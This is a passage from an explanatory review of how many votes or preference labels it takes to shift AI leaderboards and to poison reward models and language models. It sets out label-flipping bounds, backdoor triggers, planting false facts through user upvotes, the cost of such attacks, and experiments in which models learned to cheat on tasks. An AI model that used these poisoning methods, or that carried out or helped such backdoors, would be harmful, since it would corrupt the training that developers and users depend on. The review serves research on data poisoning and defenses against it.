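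Removing data at random does far less harm. In each of 100 trials, Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the human Chatbot Arena votes, and the same model stayed on top in 77 of them. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials.

MT-bench was the most robust of the AI platforms. It has 80 carefully written questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain the difference. This is plausible but untested, and another possible explanation is that MT-bench compares only six models, which may be further apart. The gap between the top models clearly matters. When the researchers removed every battle involving the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of two. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models,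 it required dropping 63.

Rankings from human and model judges were similarly fragile, and neither kind was consistently harder to change. On Chatbot Arena, changing first place took two votes in the human-judged ranking and nine in the model-judged one, but changing the top three took 29 and 24. On MT-bench, the model-judged ranking was easier to change at every cutoff tested. The comparison covers only how much each verdict affects the ranking, not what an attacker must spend to corrupt one.

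### Dropping votes and buying them

The 0.003% figure does not show how many votes an attacker would need, because attackers can rarely delete other people's votes, and Huang and colleagues chose which ones to drop with the full record in front of them. An attacker on a live site must vote on whichever pair of models comes up, with the names hidden, while honest votes keep arriving. Simulated vote-rigging attacks on Chatbot Arena have needed a few hundred votes.

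Site operators delete votes, for example when they filter out spam. A filter that removed those two odd votes would have changed the leader without any attacker. The result also shows that the lead was tiny. An attacker might have reversed it by placing a handful of votes in the right battles, but the next day's honest votes might have reversed it too.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared dropping, flipping and adding votes on the same data. To change first place on Chatbot Arena, their search needed 5 drops, 3 flips or 9 additions. On MT-bench it needed 92 drops or 46 flips, and they found no way to change first place by adding votes within a limit of 5% of the data, or about 167 votes. A flip had about twice the effect of a drop, as the two-model formula predicts. The formula also predicts that an addition has the same effect as a drop, but additions had less. Either other models reduce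 the effect of an added vote, or the search was worse at choosing votes to add.

These counts are upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller set of votes. On WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to drop 179 votes to change the result, while Huang and colleagues dropped only 18. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that flipping 12 votes was enough, which is much closer to what a count of 18 drops would suggest.

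An attacker may also want a lead that looks convincing. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test, this time requiring the overtaking model's confidence interval to lie entirely above its rival's. This took 13 times as many changes on average. On Chatbot Arena, for example, one flip swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but a swap that met the confidence interval requirement took 12.

### One label in a reward model

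Preference labels are harder to analyze because a reward model has no single score to move. It assigns a reward to any answer to any prompt, and one label can affect some of those rewards strongly and others hardly at all. Measuring a label's influence therefore requires choosing a particular output. The calculation also requires a lot of computation, since H now has a row and a column for every adjustable parameter in the model.

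Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe a faster way to approximate one label's effect on a reward model. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on 15,000 preference labels from a public Anthropic dataset. They then estimated how much each label affected the model's error on a separate set of trusted comparisons. Compressing the data stored for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes let them process 100,000 labels in about 11 hours, while the earlier method they built on took 29 hours.

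To test the estimates, they flipped some labels to imitate biased workers. One experiment flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers, and another flipped 4.17% to favor answers that flattered or agreed with the user. They then checked whether the flipped labels had the most harmful influence scores. A randomly chosen flipped label ranked as more harmful than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, where guessing would give 50%. Other statistical detectors scored about 60%. The influence scores also identified more flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms.

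Human reviewers also found bad labels in the original data. Of the 100 labels that looked most harmful, they judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. A developer who deleted the whole suspicious group would also lose the 38 labels that the reviewers thought correct.

The method depends heavily on the trusted comparisons. As few as 50 were enough, but they had to target the suspected bias, for example by pairing concise good answers with long bad ones. When the researchers took the comparisons from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker is trying to promote would have trouble building the right set.

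These tests show that influence scores can sort labels by harm. It is less clear that the scores measure the size of each label's effect correctly, because checking them against exact influence calculations is infeasible for a model this large. Min and colleagues did find that reversing labels with harmful scores and retraining improved accuracy on the trusted comparisons, so the scores get the direction of the effect right. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the approach to direct preference optimization. Neither study provides a dependable figure, equivalent to 2/n, for how far one more label moves the trained model.

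### Votes and labels compared with orders

None of these researchers compares votes with market orders, but most of the pieces of Kyle's model have a counterpart in a two-model leaderboard.

| Market | AI feedback |
|---|---|
| An order | A vote or preference label |
| The price | A Bradley–Terry score or a reward |
| Impact per share, λ | About 2/n per vote |
| Depth, 1/λ | About n/2 votes per unit of score |
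| Liquidity, from noise trading | The honest labels collected so far |
| The market makers' pricing rule | The fitting procedure |
| Expected loss on a move of d, d²/λ | Cost of erasing a lead θ at c dollars per vote, cnθ/2 |

Depth in Kyle's market depends on how much noise trading takes place alongside the manipulator's order, so heavy trading in the past doesn't protect the price when trading is light. But a leaderboard that counts all votes equally keeps the depth it gained from past votes, even if honest voting stops. A new leaderboard, or a new model with few battles, has very little depth.

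The Bradley–Terry fit gives a false vote the same weight as an honest one with the same result, unless the site's operators identify and remove it. In Kyle's model, by contrast, market makers discount orders they expect from a manipulator.

If each vote has a fixed price, halving the move halves the cost, whereas under Kyle's formula it cuts the expected loss to a quarter. At the $2.10 estimated earlier for an honest comparison of two long answers, 144 labels would cost about $300 and 72 about $150. Votes on a public site have no fixed price.

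The comparison with markets no longer holds after the attack, because traders can profit from correcting a price, while a visitor who suspects that a model's rank is too high earns nothing by voting against it. The visitor may not even get a battle in which that model appears.

An attacker can't resell a false vote to recover any of its cost, but the loss can't grow if the truth comes out.

Correction therefore depends on later honest labels, which dilute the false ones. Suppose an attacker uses 144 votes to erase A's real 5-point lead after 10,000 battles. After another 10,000 honest battles, A will lead by about 2.5 points again, and the lead will keep moving toward 5 as more honest votes arrive. To keep the models level, the attacker must add about 1.4 votes for every 100 honest ones. A busy leaderboard can recover in weeks, but one that has stopped attracting voters may never recover.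 A preference dataset gets no new labels once the developer stops buying them, so a false label keeps its full weight in every reward model trained on that data until someone finds and corrects it.

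## What is the smallest number of flipped labels that reaches a chosen goal?

If an attack succeeds with 5,000 label flips, the minimum is at most 5,000, but a cleverer attack might need only 500. To establish a lower bound, someone has to prove that every attack with fewer flips than that bound fails. Developers need a lower bound because attackers can keep looking for a better plan. Researchers have proved upper and lower bounds for reward models and DPO, mostly by assuming a much simpler model than the ones companies train.

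### Different flips, same reward model

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers an attack by an annotator who can only flip preference labels. The annotator sees the whole labeled dataset and wants the developer to train a particular reward model.

The reward model describes each answer by n numbers, called *features*, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The features come from a language model with its last layer removed. Suppose for now that training adjusts the weights, r, but not the features. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the first answer's features minus the second's. The model then predicts that the first answer wins with probability σ(r·dᵢ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry formula. Let θᵢ (unrelated to the earlier score gap θ) be the share of labels on comparison i that favor the first answer.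 With one label per comparison, θᵢ is 0 or 1.

Training looks for the weights that make the labels most likely. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, which gives

Σ dᵢθᵢ = Σ dᵢσ(r·dᵢ).

The labels appear only in the sum on the left. If Φ is the matrix whose N columns are d₁ to d_N, that sum is Φθ. Two sets of labels with the same Φθ therefore produce the same reward model, even if they disagree on thousands of comparisons. This holds only if the data cover all n feature directions. Otherwise, several reward models could fit the labels equally well.

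An attacker who has found some labels θ_A that produce the desired reward model can now look for cheaper ones. If θ_O stands for the original labels, the problem is to

minimize Σ|θᵢ − θ_O,ᵢ|, subject to Φθ = Φθ_A and 0 ≤ θᵢ ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. If the attacker minimizes a different norm, the problem is still convex. The program allows fractions, such as flipping a third of the labels on one comparison, which is possible only if several people labeled it. With one label per comparison, the attacker has to round each θᵢ to 0 or 1, and the resulting reward model only approximates the target.

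### A case with four comparisons

Suppose the reward model has one feature and the dataset has four comparisons, with feature differences of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Every label favors the first answer, so Φθ is 6. Flipping the labels on the three small comparisons lowers it to 3, and so does flipping only the label on the large one. The right-hand side of the fitting equation is 3σ(r) + 3σ(3r), which equals 3 when r is zero. Either attack therefore produces a reward model that gives the feature zero weight, but flipping the large comparison takes one flip instead of three.

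If the attacker starts from a plan to flip two of the small comparisons, Φθ is 4. Flipping two-thirds of the large comparison reaches the same value with the fewest flips. When three people have labeled each comparison, the attacker flips two labels instead of six. When only one person has, two-thirds of a label rounds up to one, so the attacker flips the whole large comparison and Φθ overshoots to 3.

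### The lower and upper bounds

Kusaka and colleagues also derived bounds that don't require solving the program. Let δ = θ_A − θ_O be the changes made by the starting attack. Only part of δ affects the fitted reward. That part is Pδ, where P = Φ⁺Φ is the projection onto the rows of Φ, and Φ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Φ. If cost is the number of flips, then

minimum cost ≥ ‖Pδ‖₂² / ‖Pδ‖∞,

which is the sum of the squared entries of Pδ divided by its largest entry, ignoring signs. The reason is simple. Multiplying any equally effective attack by Pδ, entry by entry, and adding up the results always gives ‖Pδ‖₂², and one flip can contribute no more than the largest entry. In the four-comparison case, Pδ is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.75). The lower bound is 0.75/0.75 = 1, which is exactly what the best attack costs.

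Pδ has the right effect on the reward, so its total size, ‖Pδ‖₁, would be an upper bound if Pδ were always a possible change. But it can push some θᵢ above 1 or below 0. The proven upper bound therefore mixes some of the starting attack back in:

minimum cost ≤ the smaller of ‖(1 − s)Pδ + sδ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₁.

If Pδ stays within the limits, s is zero. Otherwise s = a/(a + b), where a is the largest overshoot and b is the smallest distance from any entry of θ_A to 0 or 1. In the four-comparison case nothing overshoots, and the upper bound is 1.5. When the starting attack flips whole labels, b is zero, so any overshoot makes the upper bound no better than the cost of the starting attack. In simulations, the minimized cost still fell between the lower bound and ‖Pδ‖₁, and these two values differed by a factor of three or four.

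The lower bound applies only to an attacker who will accept only one exact reward model. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a product more often would accept many different reward models, and some of them may take fewer flipped labels to reach.

### Why large datasets leave room for savings

The condition Φθ = Φθ_A is a system of n equations in N unknowns. With 160,800 comparisons and 3,072 features, there are more than 157,000 independent ways to change the labels without affecting the reward, although each label must stay between 0 and 1, which limits the size of each change. In the simulations, savings in flips appeared once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one. Adding features to a fixed set of comparisons can't lower the minimum number of flips, because each feature adds an equation the attacker must satisfy.

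Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on three public preference datasets and three language models. They first flipped 5% of the labels using RLHFPoison, an existing attack that makes models write longer answers. They then reduced the number of flips with the linear program and trained each model with DPO. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

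| Dataset | Model | Features | Flips saved | Added length, full attack | Added length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
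| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The savings follow the theory. They are larger on HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons) than on PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907), and they shrink as the number of features grows. The third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, has only 3,820 comparisons. After the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing, there were fewer comparisons left than features in even the smallest model, and the method saved nothing.

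Some of the reductions in flipped labels came with a weaker attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the number of flips fell from 8,040 to about 5,600, but the added length fell by half. A fair test would compare this result with RLHFPoison limited to 5,600 flips. The drops for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF are within statistical error.

The experiments trained the whole model, so the features changed during training, while the linear program treated them as fixed. This makes the lower bound much weaker, because training might arrive at different features that express the same target reward. In the worst case, the n equations reduce to one, which requires the label changes, each weighted by the target reward's gap between the two answers, to add up to the same total as before. The smallest total label change that satisfies this equation is still a valid lower bound. Kusaka and colleagues consider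 it too conservative, because features that let so few flips succeed may not exist, and training may not find them if they do.

### When labels can't be split

Allowing fractional flips makes the attacker's problem easy to solve. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study DPO and allow only whole flips. They assume a *log-linear* model, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. In this model, flipping label i changes the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by a vector vᵢ that doesn't depend on the current weights.

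Training settles where the pulls cancel. Let g be the pull of the clean data at the attacker's target. The attacker has to find flips whose vectors add up to −g, or come within some tolerance t of it. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. A lower bound is much easier to get. No vᵢ is longer than 2β, where β is the DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, so

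number of flips ≥ (‖g‖ − t) / 2β.

The same argument works for the four comparisons. At a weight of zero, the clean data pull with a strength of 3. A single flip changes that pull by at most 3, so the attacker needs at least one.

Flips that push in different directions are less effective together, which allows a stronger bound. Let B be the length of the longest vᵢ, and let μ measure how closely the two most similar vectors line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No attack with K flips can succeed if

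(‖g‖ − t)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

If B is 1, ‖g‖ is 10 and t is zero, the attacker needs at least 100 flips when all the vectors are perpendicular, but the bound is only 10 when μ is 1. Because μ depends on the most similar pair, two nearly identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset lower the bound to about 10. Yang and colleagues offer an alternative test that a single duplicate barely affects, ‖g‖ − t > √K‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the most that the matrix of all the vectors can stretch any input of length 1. Passing either test rules out every attack with K flips, but there may be no such attack even when both tests fail.

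### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

An attacker who can write new comparisons has more freedom than one who can only flip labels. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, assume that this attacker can produce a pair of answers with any desired feature difference. For training with a reward model, they proved that some successful attack needs no more than about

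(λ‖ω‖² + 2N‖ω‖) / 0.28

added comparisons, in the case where each prompt gets a single answer. Here ω is the vector of target reward weights, N is the number of honest comparisons, and λ is the strength of the penalty that training places on large weights. If N is 10,000 and both λ and ‖ω‖ are 1, the formula gives about 72,000 added comparisons, seven times the honest data. Far cheaper attacks may exist.

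For DPO they also proved a lower bound. Apart from rounding, the attacker must add at least

(λ/0.28)(D − e)² − N

comparisons, where D is the distance between the weights of the target model and those of the reference model, e is an allowance for missing the target slightly, and λ now penalizes moving away from the reference model. Subtracting N allows for the possibility that every honest comparison already favors the attacker's target. When N is large, the result is often negative and therefore useless. With 10,000 honest comparisons and λ equal to 1, D has to exceed about 53 before the bound rises above zero. A change that large could multiply the odds between two answers by as much as exp(106). With λ equal to 100, a distance of 5.3 is enough. Nika and colleagues argue that real targets usually lie far enough from the reference model, but these figures suggest that the answer depends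 heavily on λ.

They compared the two training methods by dividing the DPO lower bound by the reward-model upper bound. The ratio grows with D, and they conclude that DPO becomes relatively harder to attack as the target moves away from the reference model. But when the DPO bound is negative, the ratio doesn't indicate which method is safer.

The term that grows with the dataset is in this work's upper bounds, and the DPO lower bound falls as the dataset grows. Yang and colleagues seem to mistake the upper bounds for lower bounds when they describe the work as showing that an attacker needs to add a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the dataset.

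### Feedback collected during training

In online training, the algorithm requests new comparisons as it learns. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study an attacker who intercepts the answers. The algorithm compares each new behavior with a fixed baseline several times and averages the results. The attacker leaves the answers alone if the behavior matches the attacker's target, and otherwise replaces them with answers that make the behavior look worthless.

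They proved that the number of altered answers is at most the number of comparisons requested for each behavior times the number of behaviors the algorithm has to try. This upper bound counts every answer, because the attacker might have to alter them all. The total is limited because the algorithm stops requesting comparisons once its reward estimates are certain enough. It grows with the square of the desired accuracy, so learning the rewards ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many answers.

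Their defense assumes that the attacker can alter at most C of the m answers about any one behavior, and that the developer knows C. The algorithm raises each average result slightly, and by more when the average is low, so that it still gives enough comparisons to a behavior the attacker has marked down. For small C, the defense needs about as many comparisons as the undefended algorithm, and for larger C the number grows in proportion to C. No defense works against an attacker who can alter every answer.

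In a simulated grid world, the defended algorithm chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as the undefended algorithm without an attack. But the attacker could alter only a tiny share of the comparisons. With the settings used, the formulas give an m of about 8 trillion comparisons for each behavior, of which the attacker could alter about 5 million, or one in 1.6 million. With the same accuracy settings, the proof can never cover a larger share, however many comparisons the developer collects. A practical system might tolerate far more corruption than the proof guarantees.

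### Guarantees for the defender

A proof that K bad labels can't move a model by more than some amount also gives a lower bound on manipulation cost, since an attacker who wants a larger move needs more than K labels. Research on image classifiers calls such a proof a *certificate*. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) gives each test image its own certificate, a lower bound on how much tampering with the training data it takes to change the predicted class. The method splits the data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote. One bad example can affect only one classifier's vote, so the winning margin determines how many bad examples the result can withstand.

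These certificates cover small attacks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 50,000 training examples. The method certified correct answers for more than 46% of test images against 10 bad examples and about 34% against 20. A developer could train separate reward models on separate batches of labels in the same way. The certificate would cover the models' vote on a given pair of answers, but not the behavior of a language model trained on those votes.

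*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) offers a guarantee designed for preference labels. The length of vᵢ shows how much damage flipping label i could do, and it is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label. A developer can therefore calculate it before training and remove the K comparisons that could do the most damage, without knowing which labels are false. Removing the large comparison from the four-comparison case leaves three with a difference of 1 each, so the attacker needs two flips instead of one to cancel the model's preference.

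For every possible set of up to K flips, the gradient then differs from that of clean training on all N comparisons by at most

removal bias + Ks/(N − K),

where s is the largest potential damage among the comparisons that remain. The removal bias is the error caused by discarding data, and the developer pays it even if nobody attacks. Turning this into a limit on the model's weights requires a log-linear model whose weights stay within a bounded region during training. The limit can also be loose, because it divides the gradient error by a measure of curvature that may be very small. The developer must choose a K at least as large as the real number of flips, or the guarantee fails.

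They tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from a dataset of Reddit preferences, flipping 30% of the labels to make the test severe. When the attacker flipped the most damaging labels, removing the 48,000 riskiest comparisons reduced the divergence between the model and a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target model, the best version's divergence was only 9% lower than that of DPO with the same penalty for moving away from the reference model. At the $2.10 per label estimated earlier, 48,000 comparisons would cost about $100,000. With fewer flips, discarding honest data could do more harm than the attack.

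*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) bounds the loss in performance when an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the data, including the answers themselves. Its algorithm alternates between choosing the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that best agree with one another and refitting the reward model to them. If the data cover every feature direction well, the loss is nearly proportional to ε. With weaker coverage, it grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε. For 1% corruption, those roots are 0.1 and 0.32, so weak coverage makes a small amount of corruption much more harmful in the worst case.

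The other factors in these bounds are a bigger problem for language models. One bound is proportional to √ε times d^1.5, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, 1% corruption, one step per task and every other constant set to 1, it allows a loss of about 26,000. Because rewards in this model are limited in size, no policy can be worse than another by more than 128, so the guarantee is true but rules nothing out.

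Protecting labelers' privacy can make defense harder. Some systems randomly change labels so that nobody can tell what a particular person answered. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) showed that an attacker who corrupts the labels after this step is harder to defend against than one who corrupts them before it, even with linear models.

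Guarantees against random errors don't hold against attackers who choose which labels to flip. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a model of how likely each label is to be wrong and proves that the estimates converge quickly if training starts from a reward model that already predicts the clean preferences accurately. An attacker can choose flips that don't follow the assumed error pattern, and can also corrupt the starting reward model.

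In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extended the ε and √ε results to several agents learning together. They kept the linear model partly because they knew of no corruption-robust way to fit preferences beyond generalized linear models. These include a reward model with fixed features and adjustable weights, but not a neural network that learns its features from the labels the attacker has corrupted.

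## How does the damage to a trained model grow with the amount of bad feedback?

The proofs about minimum flip counts mostly assume fixed features, which large neural networks don't have. For those networks, researchers have to run experiments in which they corrupt a known amount of training data, train a model on it and measure how its behavior changes. Repeating this with different amounts gives a dose–response curve, the nearest counterpart to the square-root law for market orders.

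When a developer buys more honest data, an attack becomes more expensive if the damage depends on the share of the data that is bad, but not if it depends on the number of bad items.

### A curve measured in percentages

Early attacks on preference data tested only a few amounts of bad data. RLHFPoison, an attack meant to lengthen a model's answers, flipped 5% of the labels, using a method called RankPoison to select them. Rando and Tramèr's 2023 attack on RLHF was meant to plant a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a *trigger*, such as a secret word. The backdoor was supposed to make the model comply with any harmful request. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues note in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was corrupted.

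*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared many models under the same attacks by training them with DPO on corrupted public preference data. The later version of the benchmark covers 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The *content injection* attack is meant to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a question ends with "What do you think?" GPT-4o-mini rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of the comparisons to include the target term, a share taken from an earlier attack, Best-of-Venom. The *alignment deterioration* attack uses the same trigger to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, and swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the comparisons. Both attacks also add the trigger to the prompts, so a labeler who can only choose between two answers couldn't carry them out.

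To find the curve, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share r from 0.01% to 5% for three models and two names. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of f, the frequency with which a model mentioned the name. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the line is

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41,

which implies these frequencies:

| Poisoned share | Answers mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
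| 2% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 19% |
| 5% | 79% |

Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies how often the model mentions Tesla by about 4.2. In markets, by contrast, each additional share traded moves the price less than the one before. The fit by Fu and colleagues suggests that small amounts of poisoned data don't change this model substantially, since poisoning 1% of the data makes it mention Tesla in only one answer in 400. They nevertheless conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model.

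The exponential growth must stop at some point, since three of the six fitted lines pass 100% before the poisoned share reaches 5%. The fit can also be far off within the tested range. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, the line gives about 6.5% at a share of 3%, but the main experiment in *PoisonBench* measured an increase of 65 percentage points at that share. The evidence supports a curve that starts low, climbs steeply and then flattens, but it is not precise enough to estimate the cost of an attack.

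The same amount of poisoned data also has very different effects in different settings. Poisoning 3% of the data raised Llama-2-7b's mentions of Tesla by 4 points and its mentions of Trump by 96. With Llama-3-8b, replacing the conversational trigger with a word that looked out of place raised the attack's success rate from 6% to 97%. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. Preference poisoning has no formula that works across settings the way the square-root law works across thousands of stocks.

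The training method made less difference. In an alignment deterioration test on Llama-2-7b, replacing DPO with a related method, IPO, reduced the average damage from 30 points to 23. Another variant, rDPO, is designed for noisy labels but reduced the damage only to 28.6. Like the guarantees against random errors, rDPO offers little protection from an attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt.

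*PoisonBench* can't show whether the share or the number of bad comparisons matters, because the dataset stayed the same size and both changed together.

### A near-constant number of documents

To separate the two, researchers have to add honest data while keeping the number of bad items fixed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* for *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text before any human feedback. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers usually do. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger preceded gibberish.

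The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the attack worked about as well.

A cost estimate based on percentages would be far too high here. If the attack required a fixed share of the training data, the 250 documents that succeeded on the smallest model would become about 5,400 on the largest. An earlier study of pretraining attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the average length used here, more than 600 times the 250 that the attack needed.

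Pretraining documents aren't feedback, and anyone can publish them on the web. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to the way developers use preference labels. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German when a trigger appeared. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. If K is the number of poisoned examples and N the total, the curve they fitted is

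success rate ≈ (2/N)^(0.9^K).

Under this formula, a dataset 100 times as large requires only about 16% more poisoned examples. The formula puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 examples, well below the measured range, so it is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the count. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit about as well. The learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each example, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

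A simplified reward model shows why honest data might not dilute a backdoor, although none of these studies makes this calculation. Suppose one feature equals 1 when an answer shows the attacker's chosen behavior after the trigger, and 0 otherwise. No honest comparison contains the trigger, so only poisoned comparisons change this feature's weight, w. Each one raises it by

η(1 − σ(w)),

where η is the learning rate and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula. If w starts at zero and η is 0.1, ten poisoned comparisons give the attacker's answer a 61% chance of winning, and 100 give it about a 90% chance. The number of honest comparisons doesn't appear in the calculation.

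On a leaderboard, by contrast, every honest vote between A and B bears directly on the gap the attacker wants to change.

Real features overlap, so later clean training can weaken a backdoor. In one fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning, and the clean data eventually reduced the success rate to nearly zero. Training directly against the behavior was much faster. For the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30%. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive. An attacker who needs the behavior to last until release may therefore need more than 250 documents.

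### One user and a few hundred upvotes

Ordinary users of a chatbot can't write its training examples, but some developers train on users' upvotes and downvotes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one user could influence a model with prompts and votes alone. The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to state a falsehood some of the time, then upvotes the false answers. The simulation used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, and trained it mainly with KTO, a method that learns from votes on single answers.

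One attack was meant to teach the model about an imaginary animal called a wag. On multiple-choice questions, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 65% when the attacker's prompts included the test question, and to 51% when they didn't. It reached 97% when the attacker could write the training examples directly. Scores on a short general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the attack.

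For a false claim about financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. It was still 73% when 100 poisoned examples were diluted with 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues concluded, as Souly's team had, that success depends mainly on the number of bad examples. They suggested that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the false claim because it is mostly unrelated to it. They tested at most 100 clean examples for each bad one, and a popular product could collect far more.

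The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack made the model write insecure code in 60% of its solutions but didn't make it volunteer the false facts. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the falsehood. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favor something it already does than to replace what it knows with a new claim. DPO also reduced the effect, to 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers, although the researchers call these results comparable to those with KTO.

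Collecting 200 copies of the false answer would take only about $90 of labor. Zephyr produced that answer in 68% of attempts, so an attacker would need about 300 prompts, at one minute each and the $18 an hour that annotators earned on Prolific. This is a rough estimate for a simulated attack. It leaves out the cost of avoiding the developer's filters and assumes that the developer trains on all the votes.

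### When honest data helps the attacker

Honest data did little to stop the attack in experiments by Souly's and Hillel's teams. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which honest data made the attack work.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then trained it on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones that the original model had written for other users. The new model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt included the name Michael, and never otherwise.

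Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. When the total stayed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German output peaked at 59% with 30% of the data poisoned, and was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned. A measure of manipulation cost that always rises with the poisoned share therefore can't describe these results.

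Clarke and colleagues explain it with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so training could link German to either one. Fine-tuning tends to change the model as little as possible, which favors linking it to the task, because the task is a much stronger signal than a single name. An ordinary question from Michael then has no effect. Clean lists show that the task doesn't call for German, which leaves the name as the explanation. With K poisoned and M clean examples, the share of the trait that transfers is

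L = 1 / (1 + c/K + c/(a + qM)).

Here q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Their illustrative values are 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With these values, identical tasks and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data, 37% with 1,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6% no matter how much clean data the developer adds.

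In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the backdoor. When the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the effect instead of strengthening it. Clean data from an unrelated task didn't help the attacker, and removing the names from the prompts eliminated the effect.

The same thing happened with examples that showed a model cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction to cheat. When all the examples were of this kind, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When 20% were and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%.

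These experiments used small models that learned from example answers, so they don't show that clean preference labels strengthen an attack in the same way. But they do cast doubt on checking purchased data by training a test model on one vendor's batch. A developer could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing that batch with honest data bought from other vendors.

### The cost of passing a screen

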